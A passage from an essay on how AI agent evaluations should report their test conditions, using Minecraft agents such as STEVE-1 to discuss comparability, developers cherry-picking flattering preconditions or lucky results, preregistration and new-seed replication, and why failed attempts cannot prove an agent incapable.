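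This doesn't work for a benchmark with thousands of tasks. Nobody will read 3,452 lines, so testers need to report an average or a profile, state the sampling method, and put the individual results in a data file. People will also keep quoting the highest number without its conditions, whatever the report contains. Keeping good records also takes time, which is a burden for a small team.

If each team chooses its own conditions, their results may not be comparable, but leaving the conditions out of the reports only hides the differences, as with STEVE-1's scores of about 17 and 11 for collecting wood. Even results on the same named benchmark may not be comparable. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI tested its o3 model on a biology benchmark after replacing the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the change, readers might have compared the score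 with results from the original version.

Teams can make their results easier to compare by testing a small set of common conditions as well as their own. For example, every Minecraft agent could attempt ten tasks from the same 50 seeds with an empty inventory. NAAIMES advises always scoring every model the same way, but whether models should get identical prompts depends on the purpose.

When agents have different interfaces, such as one that plays from the screen and one that writes code, no choice of starting state or prompt will isolate the difference in skill. A tester can still compare them as complete systems. That is enough for someone choosing between them, but not for a researcher who wants to know which model navigates better.

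The most serious objection to conditional reports is that they encourage developers to choose flattering preconditions. For example, "Create a wooden pickaxe" sounds harder than it is when the agent starts with the materials, looking at a crafting table. Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time under all 300 combinations in the planks grid. With ten attempts at each, about ten of the combinations will show five or more successes by luck alone. A developer could publish only those and report success rates of at least 50% with accurate counts, even though the true rate is 20%.

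Developers can limit selective reporting by committing to the conditions before testing and publishing every result. Before advertising a result, they can repeat the test on new seeds. They can also pair each demanding precondition with a test that removes it. For example, a result for crafting a pickaxe beside a crafting table would come with one for an agent that starts ten blocks from the table.

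*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to state clearly what an evaluation is for and which uses it should inform. Readers can then more easily see whether the test conditions match the stated use. For example, if the stated use is helping beginners, an evaluation in which every agent starts with a full set of tools has tested the wrong conditions.

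These rules can't stop a developer from testing in private and not reporting the failures. Outsiders who repeat the published entries will catch rates inflated by luck, but they can't easily discover what the developer left out unless they have access to the agent and time to test it. Readers also need some knowledge of the domain to recognise when a starting condition makes the agent look more capable. A Minecraft player will easily see how much work a nearby crafting table saves, but few people could judge how much the starting position of a robot's elbow helps.

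Finally, a report can list what an agent can't do, using the same fields as for its abilities. "Makes planks from a single prompt without logs: near zero" is one of the most useful findings in the STEVE-1 paper, because it tells users that the obvious prompt almost never works. A report can also give an upper bound on the success rate after repeated failures, and note where the rules of the game make success impossible.

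The objection holds for the claim that an agent can't do something under any conditions. No number of failed attempts can establish this, because they cover only some of the possible conditions. Someone deciding whether an agent is safe to release can't wait for such a proof. They have to judge how likely it is that somebody will find a prompt, tool or starting state that the evaluators missed, and that judgement can be wrong even if every entry in the report is accurate.
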